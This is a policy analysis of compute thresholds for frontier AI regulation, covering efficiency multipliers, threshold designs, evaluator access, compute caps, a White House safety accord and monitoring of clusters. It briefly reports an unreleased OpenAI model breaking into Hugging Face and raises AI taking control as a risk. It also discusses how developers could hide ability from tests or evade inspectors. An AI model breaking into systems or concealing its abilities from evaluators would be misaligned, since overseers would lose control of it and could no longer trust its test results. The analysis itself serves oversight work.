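Training choices can worsen the measured score while leaving the ability intact. Kaplan raised this objection to loss limits, and it is serious because of the exponent in the scaling law. With a γ of 0.05, a recipe that raises the reducible loss by 3% on the test text appears to have little more than half its true multiplier. A regulator would want shared test sets that developers have not seen, covering many kinds of text and task, and auditors who can read the training code and data. An auditor could also fine-tune the model briefly on text in the same format as the test. If the loss drops sharply after very little training, the model was probably unfamiliar with the format rather than lacking the ability.

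Keeping tests hidden takes ongoing effort. A company can record any questions an evaluator sends to a model on its servers, but if it hands over the model instead, it risks losing its most valuable asset. Testers can run the model on a secure machine that neither side fully controls, or retire questions after use and keep writing new ones. Both options cost money every year.

A developer can also split a project into several runs. Four specialised models trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP each are all below California's threshold, but a developer who combines them into one system has used 1.6 × 10²⁶. To catch this, auditors would trace a finished model back through its code, saved checkpoints and cluster logs to every run that contributed to it. Splitting makes no difference if the regulator derives effective compute from the finished system's scores instead of counting operations.

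The easiest way for a developer to lower its reported multiplier is to choose a favorable reference recipe, because this requires no deception about the model. A new recipe might have a multiplier of 3 when compared with last year's recipe and 50 when compared with one from 2019. Tuning the reference recipe carefully lowers the multiplier further. Companies have the opposite incentive when they talk to investors, so an auditor could compare what a company tells each audience. The regulator can remove most of the developer's freedom over the reference recipe by fixing one, publishing its code and data, and having an independent team tune it and fit the curve.

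Developers who want to cheat will choose the measure that the regulator checks least, so a fair system has to apply the same checks to everyone, which is a long way off. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also supported giving evaluators employee-like access, according to Chan and Huamani. These plans are voluntary, and a company that lets evaluators in may get a higher published figure than one that refuses.

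### Should efficient developers carry more of the burden?

Suppose evaluators could measure every multiplier perfectly. Two companies each train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, one with a multiplier of 1 and the other with a multiplier of 4. With an adjusted threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, only the second company has duties, although both used the same number of chips for the same time.

The case for this is that compute was only ever a stand-in for capability. The second model is as capable as one trained with the reference recipe on 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so if danger rises with capability, the public has the same reason to worry about both. On this view, the raw threshold is the unfair one, because it imposes duties on a company that wasted compute and exempts a rival with a better model. McCandlish accepted much the same reasoning when he recommended a lower threshold that he expected to affect his own company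 most.

However, society usually wants efficiency. A better recipe saves electricity and lets universities and start-ups do work that only the largest companies could once afford. A rule that raises a developer's burden each time it finds an improvement gives it less reason to look for one. The rule also rewards secrecy if regulators calculate multipliers from the methods that developers disclose, because a company that publishes its research will look more efficient than one that uses the same recipe but hides it.

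The strength of the first objection depends on the duties. At Heim and Koessler's price of roughly $70 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, the company with a multiplier of 4 spends about $35 million instead of $140 million. It would not give up a saving of $105 million to avoid writing a transparency report. A company has much more to gain by hiding its progress under a hard cap, because if no company may exceed 10²⁶ effective FLOP, a better recipe can make a model cheaper but not better.

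The objection about secrecy is harder to answer, because companies already have commercial reasons to hide their methods. Rating finished models by their scores avoids that problem but gives companies a reason to hide ability instead, which is worse for safety if it discourages them from finding out what their own models can do. A regulator could counter this by assuming a high multiplier for any developer that refuses independent testing. In the earlier example, a company with a central estimate of 10²⁵ would count as 3.7 × 10²⁵ until it let evaluators in, and an efficient company with accurate records would benefit from sharing them.

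## How could a rule use adjusted compute?

Lawmakers can write a multiplier into a law that compares adjusted compute with a threshold. They can also use one in the background, to decide how low a raw compute threshold should be or which models need testing. Background use requires less precision, because a rough estimate of the largest multiplier in the industry is often enough.

### Five designs and who supports them

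The simplest design is a lower fixed threshold, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP that McCandlish recommends. This is equivalent to applying the same high multiplier to every developer. If lawmakers want to cover every model with adjusted compute above 10²⁶ FLOP, and no developer has a multiplier above 10, a raw threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP will cover all of those models. But it will also cover inefficient models with much less adjusted compute, and it will start to miss efficient ones once any developer's multiplier passes 10.

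A threshold that falls every year can keep up for longer. If T₀ is the starting threshold and g is the yearly gain in efficiency, the threshold after t years is

T = T₀ ÷ gᵗ

| Years after the start | Threshold at 3× a year (FLOP) | Threshold at 10× a year (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |

If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of three each year, a result that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start takes 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, and the threshold falls to the same figure. In *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, Bas recommends updating a compute threshold periodically, as do Heim and Koessler. Periodic updates are less rigid than a yearly schedule because a regulator can look at new evidence before each change.

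A schedule lowers the threshold even if nobody acts, whereas the European Commission has left its threshold at the 2023 figure. But any error in the schedule's assumed rate compounds each year. Suppose the law assumes that efficiency grows 3× a year. After three years, the threshold is 3.4 times too low if efficiency really grows 2× a year, and 37 times too high if it grows 10×.

As a threshold falls, it also gradually covers more of the small companies, universities and individual researchers that Pistillo and colleagues want to protect. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.6 million, and cheaper chips would lower that cost.

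Outright support for a threshold on adjusted compute is rare. *Beyond Compute* comes close with a weighted framework. Watson argues that measures based mainly on computing power miss other sources of capability, such as cooperating agents and the software that lets a model plan and use tools. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus argued more narrowly, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, that loss is a better basis for limits than compute alone because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from better compute efficiency. Heim and Koessler, by contrast, would keep effective compute out of regulation for now.

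Using raw compute to select models for capability tests has much broader support. Heim and Koessler recommend it, as do Pistillo and colleagues, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts compute as an initial filter. The regulator doesn't need a multiplier for any individual model, but must still set the compute threshold low enough to catch efficient models.

The remaining design puts duties on the developer as a whole. California's SB 53 partly does this, since its heaviest duties depend on the company's revenue as well as its models' compute. Under *The Great American AI Act discussion draft*, a proposed federal bill, licensed auditors would check a frontier developer's compliance and judge whether its safety framework, policies and risk monitoring are adequate. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles for legislation, which include embedded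 evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. These evaluators could follow all of a company's work, including models that never reach a threshold.

### Four invented models

These designs give different results for four invented models:

| Model | Raw compute (FLOP) | Multiplier | Adjusted compute (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| B | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6 | 3 × 10²⁶ |
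| C, a hazardous biology model | 3 × 10²⁴ | 0.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| D | 4 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 | 2 × 10²⁵ |

Suppose A and B come from companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, C from a university, and D from a start-up.

| Rule | Models covered |
| --- | --- |
| Raw threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | A |
| Raw threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP | A, B and D |
| Threshold that started at 10²⁶ FLOP and fell 3× a year for three years | A, B and D |
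| Adjusted threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP | A and B |
| Raw filter at 10²⁵ FLOP, then a good test | A and B |
| Duties on developers with revenue above $500 million | A and B |

The raw threshold of 10²⁶ misses B, which has the most adjusted compute of the four models. Lowering it to 10²⁵ covers B but also D, whose developer spent about $28 million on a model that the reference recipe could match for half that amount. The falling threshold already covers both after one year.

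The adjusted threshold and the filter both select A and B. To apply the adjusted threshold, the regulator needs a multiplier for every model that might qualify, including small ones. With the filter, the regulator needs to test only three models and can test them directly for dangerous abilities. The adjusted threshold is better at catching extremely efficient models. If B had taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP with a multiplier of 15, its adjusted compute would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but under the filter the regulator would not have tested it.

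Fairly large measurement errors would not change these results. B stays above the adjusted threshold as long as the evaluator puts its multiplier above 2, a third of the true value. D would exceed the threshold only if the evaluator put its multiplier above 2.5, five times the true value. A's result is the most vulnerable to error, because a measured multiplier below 0.5 would exempt it. The law could prevent this by using raw or adjusted compute, whichever is higher.

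No general threshold in the table covers C. The adjustment moves C further below the thresholds because its low training efficiency halves its count, although training efficiency doesn't measure how dangerous C's field is. The falling threshold would reach C after about 3.2 years, along with every chatbot of the same size. Lawmakers would have to multiply C's raw compute by a risk weight of at least 34, or its adjusted compute by at least 67, to bring it up to 10²⁶ FLOP. The biological threshold of 10²³ FLOP in the revoked US executive order would have covered C easily.

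The developer rule would cover C if the company behind A had built it, but it would miss B if B came from a well-funded laboratory with little revenue. A test based on total research spending could fix that, because a multiplier of 6 usually takes many experiments to achieve, and their cost appears in the company's accounts even if the final run was cheap. A test based on the cost of a single training run would not, because that cost is roughly proportional to the run's FLOP. A threshold of $50 million per run would cover only A, just like the raw threshold of 10²⁶. Even a test based on total research spending could miss a company that copied B's recipe or started from a downloaded model.

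### The timing problem

An evaluator can measure B's multiplier only once B exists, but some duties have to start before then. A developer needs to secure its computers before a thief can copy the model, and to monitor the model during reinforcement learning, when it learns to act. Duties that start at release would come too late for some models. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Anthropic's internal model from November 2026 is also unreleased, and it scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心.

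Rules that define models by capability have the same problem. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. The framework essentially covers general-purpose models at least as capable as today's most advanced ones. Until developers can test a model, they have to guess whether it will qualify.

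Raw compute is known in advance, and for the largest runs it is enough to show that they exceed the threshold. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov guesses that a pretraining run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Its adjusted compute would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP unless the multiplier were below 0.07. The multiplier matters for runs like B's, which are below the threshold on raw compute but well above it after adjustment.

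Forecasts from small runs are a partial answer. Kaplan values loss for forecasting a model's strength, and it can also help forecast a multiplier. B's developer could train small models with both the new recipe and the reference recipe, find the multiplier at each size, and extend the trend to larger models.

Suppose the multiplier is 3 at 10²² FLOP and grows by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute. B's run is 5,000 times larger, or 3.7 tenfold increases, so the forecast is 3 × 1.2^3.7, or about 5.9. With 10% growth the multiplier would be 4.3, and with 30% it would be 7.9. Every figure in this range puts B above the adjusted threshold, so the regulator can impose the early duties with some confidence. For a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same assumptions give a range from 4.1 to 7.1. The model would need a multiplier of 5 to reach the threshold, so the regulator couldn't tell from the forecast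 whether it would.

A pretraining forecast also misses whatever the developer adds later, such as the reinforcement learning that set o3 apart from GPT-4o. And the developer runs the small experiments itself, so it could choose sizes or settings that make the new recipe look worse than it is.

A rule could start with a provisional figure and correct it later. Before training, the regulator would use the forecast or the developer's last measured multiplier, whichever is higher. Evaluators would measure the model after pretraining and again after post-training, and the developer's duties would change with the results. The provisional figure should err on the high side, because a developer can relax its security later but cannot recall a stolen model.

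New developers have no earlier multiplier, so the regulator might assume one of 10. For those companies, an adjusted threshold of 10²⁶ would then act as a raw threshold of 10²⁵ until someone tested the model. That is nearly the same as a filter followed by tests, so the two designs would differ less in practice than in principle.

### Limiting the compute used to improve capabilities

Even a perfectly timed test may lead to action too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules under which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Someone could steal the company's algorithms even if the model were never deployed. Westover also argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so commercial pressure could turn the process into a formality.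 These are reasons not to rely on the test in a filter-and-test rule, however well the filter works.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit how much compute AI companies use to improve capabilities, through law or voluntary commitments. Their November proposal deals with the definition such a limit would need. A substantial cut in the compute it covers should substantially slow AI progress, even if companies change or relabel their work to avoid the limit. Experts should also mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

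A definition that counted everything an AI company does would meet all these conditions, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one. It would let companies use their remaining compute for safety research and for serving outside users, which spreads power and information about what models can do. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress, and they worry little about activities that use little compute. If the definition proves too hard to apply, they suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

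Larsen and Dean's proposed 15% cap depends on a definition of this kind. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. That includes experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and the inference that supports this work. In their illustration, the share of a company's compute used for capabilities falls from 66% before the limit to 20% under a moderate version, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%.

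Larsen and Dean also explain how to check the figures. The company would log every job with its chip-hours, its owner and the code or model involved, and convert different chips into a common unit such as H100 equivalents. It would publish the totals regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work. They think this basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

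A cap like this doesn't require a multiplier for any model. It also limits the experiments that raise multipliers, which a threshold on finished models doesn't do directly. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly any limit on the inputs to AI research requires company-wide reports. Otherwise, a company could obey the rule on the chips that auditors watch and break it on the others.

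The main alternative to a compute cap is a deployment lag, which is a delay before a company may use its newest models for its own research. With a six-month lag, for instance, researchers could use only models that are at least six months old, or newer ones that are no more capable. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate a cap as about as good as a lag or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows progress immediately and a lag has longer-term benefits.

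Researchers also disagree about where extra compute for safety should come from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) built an economic model of a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline version, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule that also takes compute from capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. Larsen and Dean would instead give customers a much larger share. Gan's result is not strong evidence against their proposal, because the starting probabilities are assumptions and the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability.

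### What the White House accord asks of companies

Any of these rules would work better if companies counted compute and tested models in the same way. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the largest American AI companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. The agreement is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026.

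The rest of the accord describes four layers of control inside each company:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

None of these layers sets a FLOP count, a loss limit or a multiplier. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause on outside auditors, who assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could therefore approve two companies that use different measures of risk.

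The accord creates no new legal duties, though it mentions possible future laws or regulations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation that Trump called "morally binding" and Amodei called only "a start". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety.

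When OpenAI published its loss figures in November, Altman suggested in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that discussing perplexity could help fulfil the accord's pledge on standards. The accord's regular meetings would be a natural place to agree on a shared test set, a fixed reference recipe, and a way to count resumed pretraining or text generated by a larger model, but the accord doesn't require companies to agree on anything when they meet.

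### Monitoring large clusters

The accord covers only American companies, but many advocates of slower AI development want an international agreement. According to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Most proposed agreements rely on inspectors watching large computing clusters, so they depend on how much compute a dangerous model needs.

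An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP in a year. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep about 7,900 of these chips busy for that long. If training efficiency keeps improving, a hidden project needs fewer of them each year for the same result:

| Years from now | H100s needed at 3× a year | H100s needed at 10× a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 2,600 | 790 |
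| 2 | 880 | 79 |
| 3 | 290 | 8 |

Inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding 7,900 chips. They could easily miss 290, which fit in 37 eight-chip servers, and newer chips would shrink the number further.

McCandlish's disclosure lowers the starting point. According to backslashN, Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international agreement, would make algorithmic progress public because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit it. Another commenter in the thread, 2001zhaozhao, concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumes, and that a pause therefore cannot last as long.

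A simple formula shows how much shorter the pause would be. If a dangerous model needs F FLOP today, and a hidden group can use U FLOP without detection, the group catches up after

years = ln(F ÷ U) ÷ ln g

where g is again the yearly gain in efficiency. Take a group with 1,000 unmonitored H100s and a year to run them, which gives it 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the group catches up after 2.9 years at 3× a year. If the model needs only 10²⁶, which is what Nesov's guess about the improvements of 2026 implies for Fable 5.0, the group catches up after 1.9 years. At 10× a year, the figures are 1.4 and 0.9 years.

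The formula assumes that the hidden group gets every algorithmic improvement. Without any, 1,000 chips would take about 24 years to perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Keeping algorithms secret could therefore protect an agreement as much as inspecting clusters does, and Plan A's openness makes monitoring harder. Lifland and colleagues make a similar argument for the United States slowing down first, because Chinese companies would then have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

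The real decline could be slower than the table suggests if a limit on training runs also slows algorithmic progress, as Forethought argues. Larsen and Dean do not count on this slowdown. They expect the one-year delay from their compute cap would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and they would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A or MIRI's Plan S. If such an agreement fixed the cluster size that inspectors watch, it would go out of date as a fixed FLOP threshold does. Governments could write yearly reductions into the treaty from the start so they would not have to negotiate each one.
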